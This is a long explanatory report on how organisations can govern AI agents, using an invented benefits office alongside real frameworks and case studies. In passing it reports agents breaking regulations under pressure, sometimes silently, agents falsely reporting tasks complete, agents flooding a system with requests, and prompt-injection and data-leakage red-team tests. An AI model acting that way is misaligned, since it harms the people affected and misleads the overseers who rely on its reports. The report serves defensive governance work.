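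Outsiders can also mislead an agent with ordinary lies, as someone did with the forged board papers. Anthropic tested this by having a model make ten to fifteen decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which gave false reports at a set rate. The sources overlapped, so the model could in principle detect contradictions. When the false reports became frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models are evidently harder to fool, but people will keep trying to deceive an office that pays out public money.

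### Actions that take effect before anyone looks

At 20 steps per claim, the invented agent takes 20,000 steps a day, or one every 1.4 seconds over eight working hours. IMDA warns that at such speeds people struggle to detect and stop an unauthorised action before it does harm, and that watching continuously tires them.

Older software can act fast too, as Knight Capital's runaway router showed. But officials can take their time reviewing a script's rule before it stops any payments, whereas nobody has approved an agent's payment or a rule that dictates it. The check has to come from somewhere else, such as a person who confirms the payment or a limit in the payment system that the agent cannot change. In Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic withheld a payment tool from Claudius, so a person had to make each purchase.

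Fast agents can also overload the systems they are connected to. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

### What agency theory adds

In economics and law, an agent is anyone who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, as an estate agent does for a seller. People had problems with such agents long before computers. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applies economic and legal ideas about agents to AI and identifies problems of unequal information, discretion and loyalty.

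The information is unequal because the agent has processed the file and its principal has not. In the invented office, a manager sees that the agent refused a claim, and perhaps a short explanation, but she would have to repeat the work to know whether the explanation is complete. The agent needs discretion because the office cannot specify every step. If it could, it could write a script, but as it is, the agent has to fill the gaps in its instructions. Loyalty concerns whose interests the agent's actions serve. Claudius was supposed to make money for its owner but repeatedly gave its customers what they asked for instead. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the model had been trained to be helpful.

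Okamoto and colleagues present their purchasing experiments as evidence of how conflicts between an agent's principals turn out in practice. When the law conflicted with what the employee wanted, the assistant usually sided with the employee under pressure. Their results on information are more encouraging. In 96% of the 6,743 violations they classified, the assistant's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation, so a reader would have had a chance to notice. The remaining 4% gave no sign of it. Two of the four most compliant models had the highest share of these silent violations, so an organisation can't assume that a compliant model is easy to audit.

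Principals usually manage human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these will work well for AI agents whose decisions people cannot interpret and which act at great speed and scale. Unlike a caseworker, an AI agent has no job to lose if it breaks the rules. The experiments showed that telling a model about fines can change its output, but sometimes in the wrong direction, and the company pays the fine in any case. The analogy is also limited when it comes to loyalty, because Claudius's generosity, unlike an estate agent's dishonesty, can be explained without assuming that it had interests of its own. The theory does give an organisation a reason to build its controls outside the agent. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* describes proposals of this kind, including identifiers for agents and infrastructure that attributes each action to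 the agent responsible.

### Do agents need rules of their own?

There is a reasonable case that agents do not need a different kind of oversight. IMDA, which wrote a framework for agents, calls the underlying risks familiar. Agents are software built on language models, so they inherit the security holes of software and the errors and biases of models. Many also have limited autonomy. If developers have fixed the sequence of tasks beforehand, as most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had done, testers can check the system stage by stage, much as they would check older software.

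Many laws also apply regardless of the technology used. Robodebt's debts had no legal basis, and they would have had none if an agent or a clerk had calculated them. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from certain automated decisions whether a script or an agent makes them. A separate law for agents would have to define "agent", a term with no generally accepted definition, and suppliers could relabel their products to avoid the law. Some specialists on agents accept part of this argument. For example, the Partnership on AI examines how international law, voluntary norms and accountability mechanisms that are not specific to AI could manage the risks of agents, and where they fall short.

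Those who want new rules reply that the combination of features matters. CeRAI's *Governing AI Agents*, a report with the same title as Kolt's article, lists autonomy, tool use, multi-step action, influence and adaptability, and argues that current policy will have to adapt to systems that combine them. US bank regulators have also treated agents as different, by leaving them out of SR 26-2.

Separating an organisation's duties from the evidence that it has met them makes the dispute easier to resolve. For example, the duty to pay claimants what the law entitles them to needs no new wording for agents, but the evidence needs to change because a passed test and a sample of decisions show much less about an agent than about a script. How much it needs to change depends on whether a given difference between agents and conventional automation is one of kind or only of degree.

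| Feature | Conventional automation | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of steps | People choose them in advance | The model chooses them during the task | Kind |
| Force of a written rule | The computer executes it | The model's output may or may not follow it | Kind |
| Documents from outsiders | Data for the rule to process | Data that can also work as instructions | Kind |
| Spread of one decision | Often within one system | Often across several tools and agents | Degree |
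| Change between releases | Mostly through new input data | Also through model updates, memory and context | Degree |
| Errors over many steps | Can accumulate | Can accumulate, and are harder to predict | Degree |
| Speed | Faster than people can follow | The same, with a wider range of actions | Degree |

The differences of kind all come from letting a language model control the steps, so they shrink when developers fix the sequence and grow when developers give the model more freedom. An organisation can manage most of the differences of degree by doing more of what it already does, such as keeping fuller logs and retesting more often. But more of the usual testing will not guarantee that a model follows an instruction.

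### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face draw a more radical conclusion in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on how a program runs. Higher up, the model chooses between tools, and higher still, it decides whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, which they call fully autonomous, the system can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance.

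Mitchell and colleagues consider values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and argue that the risks to people increase each time people hand over more control. They are most worried about safety, because errors there can cost lives. In one of their examples, from 1980, US computers falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. They favour systems that leave people with some control rather than opposing agents in general, and they acknowledge that autonomy has benefits.

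One reply is that risk depends not only on an agent's autonomy but also on how much damage it can do and how easily someone can undo it. An agent that chooses its own methods for scheduling internal meetings can do little damage, and someone can easily move a meeting back. The hypothetical claims agent can keep paying the wrong people, yet a ban on fully autonomous agents would not cover it, because it cannot write code and so falls well short of full autonomy.

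Human control may not provide much protection. Robodebt ran for more than four years with ministers, officials and lawyers involved. But this is a better reason to make oversight work than to remove it, and Robodebt at least had officials with the means to stop it.

The strongest reason for the ban is that a list of tools can't reliably limit the action-space of an agent that can write and run any code. An organisation normally limits an agent by listing its tools, so the invented office can prevent improper payments by removing the payment tool. But an agent that can write and run any code can make its own tools. If it also had network access and a stored password for the payment system, it might still be able to make payments without the official tool. A sealed sandbox would restore the limit, but the agent would then no longer be fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense.

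## Deciding how much autonomy a task may have

An organisation that rules out fully autonomous agents still has to decide how much freedom to give the others. It can do so in six steps: list its agents, ask whether a fixed workflow would do the job, score each action an agent could take, assign the action to a tier, record who accepted the remaining risk, and set a date for reassessment. IMDA's framework covers most of these steps but leaves the scoring to each organisation.

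### Listing the agents and ruling some out

An organisation can assess only the agents it knows about. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which an organisation accumulates agents without managing them centrally. It recommends a central system that issues an identity to every agent, tracks its permissions and links it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The invented benefits office would have to include in this system any agents built into other products, such as a new assistant in its email software.

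Some of the listed tasks will not need an agent. IMDA notes that deterministic workflows, which always follow the same steps, may suit them better. Officials can test this by asking whether they can write the steps down in advance. They can for comparing an income with a threshold, so the invented office should leave that to its script. Interpreting a letter about irregular working hours can't be reduced to fixed steps, but a language model could extract the dates and hours and pass them to the script. The model might still misread the letter, but it wouldn't choose which steps to take or have tools it could misuse.

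### What makes an action risky

For IMDA, risk depends on the likelihood of a failure and its impact, or how much harm it would do. Impact is greater in work that tolerates few errors, such as making payments, than in summarising internal meetings. It is also greater if the agent can see sensitive data, especially if it remembers that data between sessions. An agent with access to external systems can leak data to them or overload them with requests. Write access and a wide range of tools give it more ways to do damage. Some actions are also hard to reverse. An agent can't take back an email to someone outside the organisation, and a sale or contract made by mistake still creates obligations.

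An agent is more likely to fail as it gets more autonomy and as its task gets more complex, with more steps or more analysis at each step. Exposure to untrusted content, such as web pages or claimants' letters, allows prompt injection. If another company operates the agent, the organisation may see and control less of what the agent does. Systems with several agents or feedback loops add uncertainty.

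Separating impact from likelihood helps in choosing a remedy. In the invented office, a detailed procedure would make a wrong payment less likely, but removing the payment tool would make it impossible. At 1,000 claims a day, an error that affects one claim in 1,000 still happens about once a day. For severe harms, the office should therefore reduce the impact first.

Scoring actions separately can miss dangerous combinations. Reading a claimant's letter is harmless and paying a valid claim is routine, but an agent that does both could make a payment because of an instruction hidden in the letter. IMDA suggests taint tracing, or mapping how untrusted data could move through a system. If data from outside letters can reach the payment tool, the office should score payments on the assumption that an outsider will try to trigger one.

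### How Dayos and MSD set their tiers

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, uses tiers for its own IT support. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, an agent receives every internal request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

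The lowest tier contains 60% of tickets, such as password resets, access requests and status enquiries, which Dayos rates as low in severity and fully reversible. The agent proposes a solution, and the user confirms it or objects. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a selection of these cases biweekly, using the agent's logged reasoning and a confidence score.

Another 30% of tickets are moderately serious and only partly reversible, such as corrections to how two systems exchange data. The agent checks logs, identifies a probable cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve the fix before it runs. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to security or permissions. Dayos says it will reconsider some of these restrictions as safeguards improve.

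The agent classifies the tickets itself, which is one weakness. If it mistook a security change for a routine request, it might make the change under the wrong tier's rules unless its technical permissions stopped it. The tiers also depend on fine distinctions, since Dayos automates "access requests" but keeps the agent away from "permission modifications". Someone can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but by then an employee may already have read a confidential file.

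Dayos reports that the agent replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. It gives no error rate or audit results, so the case is a useful example of how to build tiers but weak evidence that Dayos set the boundaries between them correctly.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency based on factors such as what the agent may do, what data it can use and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a quick, light review. Those at the middle levels need an AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels need a review of how they fit into the company's IT architecture, with testing where appropriate. MSD does not consider monitoring enough for the highest levels, so it is building software that enforces policy while an agent runs. It intends to have this software in place before enabling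 those levels.

By default, MSD also confines agents in third-party products to those products, because the suppliers may not have fully tested how the agents behave across other platforms. This account, too, comes from the company and contains no failure figures. MSD's levels determine how much scrutiny an agent gets before launch, while Dayos's tiers determine what it may do afterwards, and the invented benefits office would need to decide both.

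### What a single scale hides

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, set out five levels of autonomy and name each after the user's role:

1. An operator makes the plan and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle or needs consent for a consequential action.
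5. An observer can read the logs and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

Developers can run the same model with the same tools at any of these levels, so a manager can choose a level directly. But the level does not measure danger. An agent that needs approval to book a meeting room and one that needs approval to stop someone's benefits could both be at level 4. Moving an agent from level 4 to level 5 may also add little risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a risky task poses a similar risk to one that can complete it alone.

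Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the power to affect the environment, goal complexity reflects how well an agent can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for autonomy. For efficacy, AlphaGo scores only 1 because it can affect only the game, while Claude scores 3 because it can operate a computer. An organisation that looked only at autonomy would oversee both systems in the same way.

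The efficacy rating combines the size of an agent's effects with the type of environment, which can be simulated, physical or "mediated" (people turn the agent's output into real effects). None of these types covers an agent that sends money through a payment system with no person in between, and this gap matters for office work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the rating only as initial guidance, and suggest that considering speed, scale and reversibility could improve it.

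The names of levels can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes a scale on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning the AI contributes only when a person calls on it. At Feng and colleagues' level 3, "user as a consultant", the agent takes the initiative. A policy that allowed "consultant-level autonomy" could therefore authorise either arrangement. The policy would be safer if it stated what the person does and what the agent may do without her.

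### Sorting five actions

The invented benefits office could apply Dayos's three questions to five actions its agent might take, scoring each answer from 1 (least worrying) to 3 (most worrying).

| Action | Harm if wrong | Difficulty of undoing | Difficulty of checking | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a standard request for a missing payslip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Agent acts, staff audit a sample |
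| Enter a payslip figure in the claims record | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | Caseworker approves |
| Pay a claim | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | Caseworker approves |
| Permanently delete a document that looks like a duplicate | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | Closed to the agent |
| Stop a claimant's benefit | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 | Closed to the agent |

The highest score in each row sets the tier. Averaging the scores would put payment and deletion in the same tier, even though a caseworker can usually correct a wrongly approved payment, while a wrongly approved deletion may destroy the only evidence for a claimant's appeal.

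*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses a similar rule. It scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and memory, and a single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, high risk. An agent with eleven 1s and a 3 for irreversible actions is therefore high risk, even though its average of 1.17 is well below the 1.5 that the framework associates with medium risk. Under the published rules, the average never changes the tier, because an agent counts as low risk only if every score is 1. Liu and colleagues nevertheless say that averaging helps to separate low from medium risk.

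The drawback is that many agents end up in the top tier. Liu and colleagues give regulated data a 3, so if claimants' files count as regulated, an agent that only summarises them would rank as high as one that pays out money. A system of several agents also takes the tier of its riskiest member. The invented office can limit this by rating actions instead of whole agents.

It could also redesign an action to make it safer. If "deleting" a document only moved it to an archive for a year, staff could easily restore it. The score for undoing would fall from 3 to 1, and the action would move to the middle tier.

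The middle tier needs enough staff to handle the approvals. If all 1,000 claims led to a payment and each approval took five minutes, the example office would need about 83 hours of caseworkers' time a day, or more than ten people working eight hours each. An office without that many caseworkers should give the agent fewer claims, because otherwise managers will be under constant pressure to drop the approvals.

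### Accepting the remaining risk

Some risk remains whatever limits an organisation sets, and IMDA expects the organisation to decide whether it can tolerate that risk. A named person with the authority to refuse needs to make this decision. That person should record what the agent may do, what could still go wrong and the conditions under which they accepted the risk.

OCBC, a Singapore bank, has published limits of this kind for agents at its private banking subsidiary. The agents draft memos on the sources of customers' wealth. They perform narrow tasks, start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and make no decisions on credit, risk or whether to take on a customer. Specific limits like these make it easy for a later reviewer to check whether the system still works as approved.

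The record also needs a date for reassessment. Some events should bring that date forward, and IMDA lists model updates, new tools, changes in the business, unusual behaviour and new legal requirements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue for regular reappraisal because tools or memory can greatly change what an agent can do even when the underlying model stays the same. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates that state an agent's maximum level of autonomy and lapse when changes to its tools or setting alter its behaviour. A fixed date is still necessary because all these triggers depend on someone noticing the change.

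### How a support tool comes to act alone

Suppose the invented office approves a tool in January that investigates claims and recommends payments, and a caseworker confirms each payment. By March, caseworkers have corrected almost none of the small payments, so a manager drops the confirmation for sums under €100. She raises the limit to €250 in June and to €500 in September. By December, the tool pays 850 of the office's 1,000 daily claims without confirmation. Each change had a reason, but the office's records still list the tool as decision support, and nobody has assessed it as an autonomous agent.

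Joshi, Finin and colleagues call this "authority creep" in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026). They take their account of it from *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* by Saxena, one of ARC's authors, who wrote that "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". They describe authority creep as one of the dominant failures in practice, but cite only Saxena's article for this. The mechanism is plausible, though a single article is weak evidence of how common it is.

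Signs of drift include live settings that no longer match the approval record and a number of unconfirmed actions that keeps rising while the tier stays the same. Limits may also have moved several times, always in the same direction, or staff may be unable to say who authorised the latest change. Before citing a lack of corrections as a reason to drop a confirmation, a manager should find out whether caseworkers were still checking.

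Joshi and colleagues propose making the autonomy limit part of a formal policy, so that raising it requires approval from a higher authority. Their prototype checks agents' actions against such policies, but they describe the procedure for delegating changes as an open problem. The invented office could adopt the principle without new software by letting only the person who accepted the original risk, or someone senior to her, remove a confirmation.

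IMDA suggests light review for minor changes, such as refinements to an agent's instructions, and says that changes to its autonomy may need a full governance review. That review should compare the proposed change with the original approval as well as with the current setting. In the invented office, going from €250 to €500 looked like a modest step, but going from no unconfirmed payments to 850 a day would clearly have needed a new assessment.

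## Setting permissions and testing before launch

An organisation may record in its approval that an agent can request documents but can't stop anyone's benefit. The agent will reliably keep to that limit only if the organisation builds the limit into the systems the agent uses. Before launch, the organisation also has to test whether its limits hold and how the agent behaves within them.

### Identity, ownership and access

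IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically, and recording whether it acted independently or on behalf of a particular person. Giving the agent an employee's login would be the quickest way to connect it to an office's systems, but the logs would then show the employee's name beside everything the agent did, and nobody could block the agent without blocking the employee too. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on adopting agents. According to the trade publication CyberScoop, these agencies also want each agent to have a verified identity and credentials that expire quickly.

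Each identity needs an owner. A named person is the safest of the options IMDA allows, because members of a department may each assume that a colleague is dealing with a problem, and a supervising agent can't take responsibility.

The organisation can then attach permissions to the identity. Under least privilege, the agent in the invented benefits office could read the claim it is working on but not the whole database. Its permissions could expire when it closes the claim, so that anyone who had copied its credentials could no longer use them.

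A person should not be able to give an agent more authority than she has. Suppose a caseworker in the invented office may open housing claims but not medical files, and the agent can open both because it also works for her colleagues. If it used all its permissions for every request, she could find out what a medical file contains by asking for a summary. When it works for her, the agent should have only the permissions that both of them hold. IMDA acknowledges that this is difficult with current systems, which usually fix permissions in advance and are designed for one individual per account, so they don't work well for agents that serve several people or create further agents. In the meantime, IMDA advises organisations to make permissions non-transferable and to record every delegation.

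An isolated environment limits the damage if something still goes wrong. The hypothetical office could have its agent open claimants' attachments in an environment with no connection to the payment system, so a malicious file could not reach that system.

Tight access limits what an agent can do, because it can't use information it can't see. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents and gives them as much information as possible so they can coordinate work between teams. Its case study in IMDA's framework describes stricter limits for its first agent that talks to outsiders. That agent has a separate memory, and employees check outsiders' messages before it receives them. However, the internal agents choose what goes into that memory, so the separation depends partly on how well they recognise confidential material.

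### Access controls, instructions and model-based checks

An instruction in a prompt can only influence a model's output, while other software applies an access control after the model has produced that output. If the hypothetical agent's credentials don't cover payments, the payment system will reject its payment command, whether a misread payslip, a forged letter or pressure from a manager led to it. By contrast, in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiments, an instruction to follow all applicable laws had no effect on three models under deadline pressure.

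IMDA therefore prefers fixed controls for higher-risk actions. An organisation can block a tool, let the agent read data but not change it, or build a required sequence of steps into the workflow. It can also restrict what input a tool accepts. If the invented office's payment tool accepted only a claim number and looked up the bank account itself, a letter containing a fraudster's account number could not redirect the money through that tool.

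Access controls don't check what a message says, though. The hypothetical agent needs permission to write to claimants, and that permission would also let it send a letter that reveals another claimant's illness. For risks that are hard to define in fixed rules, such as harmful content, IMDA says checks by another model can be the most effective.

Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, uses both kinds of control in an agent that completes security questionnaires. A language model checks whether each answer addresses the question and agrees with the evidence, and other software scores the answer for relevance and faithfulness to its sources. If an answer fails three times, the system stops working on it. During development, the agent made mistakes by relying on expired documents. The company solved this by labelling documents with details such as version and expiry date, so that a fixed filter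 could exclude the old ones.

A model-based check can make mistakes, and the text that misled the agent may mislead the checker too. It is safest to let such a check block actions but never authorise one that the access controls forbid.

### Terminal 3's payroll agent

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, combines several of these limits in the agent that runs its monthly payroll. According to the company's account in IMDA's framework, the human resources director issues a new digital credential before each payroll cycle. The credential specifies which employee records the agent may use, the government contribution rates, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at the sum of base salaries plus a margin.

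Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of computer hardware. The agent receives only reference codes for employees and general reasons why an item needs attention, so an attacker who manipulated the agent could not make it reveal a salary. The hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks any action the credential does not allow, and records each step in a log designed to prevent tampering.

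These controls can keep the agent within its mandate, but they can't ensure that the mandate is right. If the director entered the wrong contribution rate, the hardware would enforce it. The ceiling would also miss an error that overpaid one employee and underpaid another by the same amount. The case study is a useful description of how an organisation can enforce limits, but it is weak evidence of how well they work. It gives no test results or error rates, and Terminal 3 has an interest in presenting the design well because it sells privacy infrastructure.

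### Permissions, prohibitions and obligations

Most access controls can only allow or refuse an action. Joshi and colleagues point out that organisations also attach duties to actions they allow, such as telling the head of security about newly installed software. Their June 2026 paper describes AgenticRei, a prototype that checks an agent's actions against deontic policies, which are rules about what someone may, must or must not do. The policies can also include dispensations, which waive a duty in stated circumstances, and can specify which rule applies when two conflict.

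The invented benefits office could write a payment rule in this form:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may pay a claim if a caseworker has approved that payment |
| Prohibition | The agent must not pay into a bank account that changed in the past seven days |
| Priority | The prohibition overrides the permission |
| Obligation | After paying, the agent must send the claimant a breakdown within 24 hours |
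| Dispensation | No breakdown is necessary if the amount is the same as last month |

Suppose the agent outputs a command to pay claim 512. Before the command reaches the payment system, AgenticRei's software would reduce it to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. A policy engine separate from the language model would then look for matching rules. If it found no approval, it would refuse the payment. If it found an approval and an unchanged bank account, it would allow the payment, register the duty to send a breakdown and alert someone if the deadline passed. It would also record which version of the policy applied.

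The engine blocks anything that no rule permits, as well as any request it fails to check because it malfunctions or takes too long. This protects public money, but a fault could hold up all 1,000 of the day's claims, so the invented office would need a manual procedure for urgent payments.

In preliminary measurements on a single computer, each check took less than 10 milliseconds, which would add less than 200 seconds a day for the hypothetical agent's 20,000 steps. Joshi and colleagues measured only speed, not how many harmful actions the engine stopped or whether agents fulfilled their obligations. The engine can guarantee that it records an obligation, but it can't make the agent fulfill it. The prototype also only simulates credential verification.

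Writing the rules is also difficult. In the paper's example, a payments agent needs a treasury officer's approval for high-value transactions. The printed policy doesn't permit ordinary payments, so the engine would refuse those too unless another policy allowed them. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing the rules requires expertise in both governance and formal logic.

### Anticipatory oversight

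Permissions and run-time rules both depend on decisions that people make before the agent acts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this into a philosophical account of oversight. They argue that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing only overall patterns may reveal harm only after it has happened. In their example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week its refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision.

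Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge should write a "normative agenda" beforehand. It states the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it should hand work back to a person. The person in charge later compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda. In the invented benefits office, the purpose might be to pay correct entitlements promptly, and one limit would be that the agent can't stop a benefit. When the rules don't settle a case, the agent might have to consider that claimants with irregular earnings should not wait longer than others. It might also have to hand over any claim with contradictory documents.

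The technology has to meet three conditions for this to work. It must let the person express reasons, with their exceptions and priorities, not just a flat list of rules. It must keep records that she can realistically read and that show patterns across many actions. It must also pass her revisions on to the agent reliably and soon enough to affect its next round of work. Baum and colleagues suspect that current systems do not fully meet these conditions, and argue that organisations should defer high-risk uses until they do.

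Unforeseen situations are harder to handle. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can write a complete agenda, and rely on later inspection to find the gaps. That may help later claimants, but it comes too late for the first one affected. Requiring the agent to hand over unusual cases helps only if the system recognises them as unusual. The paper cites research in which language models did well on tidy ethical examples but struggled to separate morally relevant facts from irrelevant detail, and a claimant's file usually contains both.

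The agenda can also create an illusion of control if people fill in the documents and hold the reviews without changing anything. Even a sincere effort takes time that a busy manager may not have. Baum and colleagues also limit their account to a single person supervising one or more agents. It does not yet cover agents that negotiate with each other, or cases where an institution, such as the invented office, is in charge. They support their proposal with argument rather than experiment, and present it as an addition to oversight during the work rather than a replacement.

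### What to test besides the final answer

An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. For example, an agent processing claims might pay a claimant the correct sum after opening her neighbour's file, or make a valid payment without the caseworker's approval. IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow, including whether the agent follows procedure, asks for approval when it should and handles errors. Testers also need to check that it calls the right tools in the right order, with the right inputs and permissions.

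Testers should check both the agent's report and the result in the affected system. Baum and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers attacked working agents and some agents reported that they had completed tasks when the system's records showed otherwise. In the invented office, testers would look for the payment in the payment system.

Logs of the agent's reasoning can help explain a failure. Google and Singaporean government agencies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance, and gave it personal details the application did not need. In a significant number of cases, the agent included them anyway. In the logs, it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had received. In a related test, a malicious chatbot told the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and the agent sometimes did. A list of approved websites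 would reduce that risk without relying on the agent to recognise the attack.

Testers should also try to get past an agent's limits. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested whether an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited would reveal data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. The test covered seven user accounts and four areas of the business. From accounts with restricted access, testers asked increasingly indirect questions over several turns, then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. They also supplied partly correct technical details to see whether the agent would fill in the rest.

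When several agents work together, testers need to test each agent separately and then the whole system. In the hypothetical payslip error, one agent attached the wrong document and two others processed it correctly. Separate tests of the second and third agents would not reveal that error. Testers could plant a wrong payslip at the start and see whether anything catches it before payment.

IMDA advises organisations to test agents in conditions close to real use, and to repeat tests because an agent can respond differently to the same input. The tests produce many long records that are slow to read by hand, so organisations may use fixed checks for tool calls and have other models assess free text, with people reviewing some of the results.

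### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the example office tests its agent on 300 claims and finds no failures. If the agent fails on a proportion *p* of claims, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% failure rate, the office would still see 300 clean runs about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). It can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. If the office handles 1,000 claims a day, a 1% rate would mean about 10 failures daily.

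The general formula for this upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

To support the conclusion that the agent fails at most once a day, the office would need about 3,000 test runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs if its test plan allowed one failure. The failure rates in the table are upper limits rather than estimates, so the agent may well fail less often than they suggest. But an agent that failed on five claims a day would still have about a 22% chance of completing a 300-run test without a failure.

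The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the test claims are a random sample of the claims the agent will handle. If the office ran 30 claims ten times each and failures depended entirely on the claim, the 300 runs would count as only 30 independent tests, and the upper limit would be about 9.5%, or 95 claims a day. Repeated runs can show whether the agent is consistent, but they can't replace testing on a variety of claims.

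The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure and that the tested system is the one that goes into use. If testers missed half the failures, 300 apparently clean runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

A good overall rate can hide poor results for a small group. If 1% of claims involve a foreign pension, a random sample of 300 would contain about three, too few to judge how the agent treats those claimants. The office should test such claims separately and keep the results out of the overall rate, since adding many difficult cases would distort it. Attacks also need separate tests, because an attacker who finds one letter that works can send it again.

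Access controls follow fixed rules, so the office needs far fewer runs to test them than to test the agent's behavior. If the agent has no credentials for stopping benefits, testers can try that command through every available route and check that the system refuses it. Removing a dangerous permission therefore often takes less work than collecting thousands of clean runs to justify keeping it.

### Releasing an agent in stages

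Tests before launch can't cover everything, but organisations can limit the harm from remaining faults by starting small. TechInformed reports that CISA and its partners advise starting agents on low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before giving them more autonomy. IMDA suggests initially restricting an agent's users, tools or connected systems.

When GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025, it allowed only its own employees to use them, and only on lower-risk systems. Employees could not connect the agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for doing so. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and tested its safeguards by attacking them. It is now starting to extend access to developers in other agencies, with outside contractors to follow.

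The hypothetical office could begin with 20 randomly chosen claims a day and have caseworkers redo every one before any payment goes out. After 15 working days, it would have results for 300 real claims. Even if caseworkers missed every error, a 1% failure rate would produce about one mishandled claim a week instead of ten a day. If the first stage went well, the office could move to 100 claims a day and reach a total of 3,000 after another 27 working days.

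Starting with simple claims would be safer, but the results would apply only to simple claims. Before adding self-employed claimants, for example, the office would need to test the agent separately on their claims, even if it had handled claims from people with regular wages well.

### Which changes require a new test

A change to the agent or its surroundings can make earlier test results unreliable. IMDA warns that in a complex system, even a small change to one agent can affect others. The invented office could decide in advance what each kind of change requires:

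| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Everything, including a new random sample of claims |
| New wording in the agent's instructions | Procedure, requests for approval and a sample of ordinary claims |
| New tool or wider permission | Access limits, attacks through documents and complete claims |
| New benefit rule or document format | Affected claims, especially borderline ones |
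| Change to one of several connected agents | That agent and the whole system |

IMDA suggests a light review for refinements to a prompt. That is reasonable for managers, but the office should still run tests, because a single added line made a large difference in the purchasing experiments. The office's contract with its provider should also require notice of model updates or let the office stay on a tested version until it has checked the new one.

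Reusing the same test claims makes it easy to compare versions, but if developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes the same 300 claims, its results on them become a poor guide to how it will handle new ones. The office should keep some claims that the developers never see, and replace them once the developers have used the results to change the agent.

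## Requiring human approval for an agent's actions

Tests before launch miss some failures, and access controls that allow a correct payment also allow a wrong one of the same kind. A person can catch some of these errors at an approval point, where the agent waits for their decision. Reviewers need time, information and expertise to spot an error, and they won't have enough time if the organisation asks for too many approvals.

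### Which actions should wait

IMDA recommends approval points for high-stakes, irreversible and atypical actions. High-stakes actions include editing sensitive data and anything that could make the organisation liable. IMDA counts permanent deletion, payments and sending messages as irreversible. An action is atypical if it departs from the agent's usual work, such as when a delivery agent picks a route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own limits, such as a price above which a shopping agent must ask for approval.

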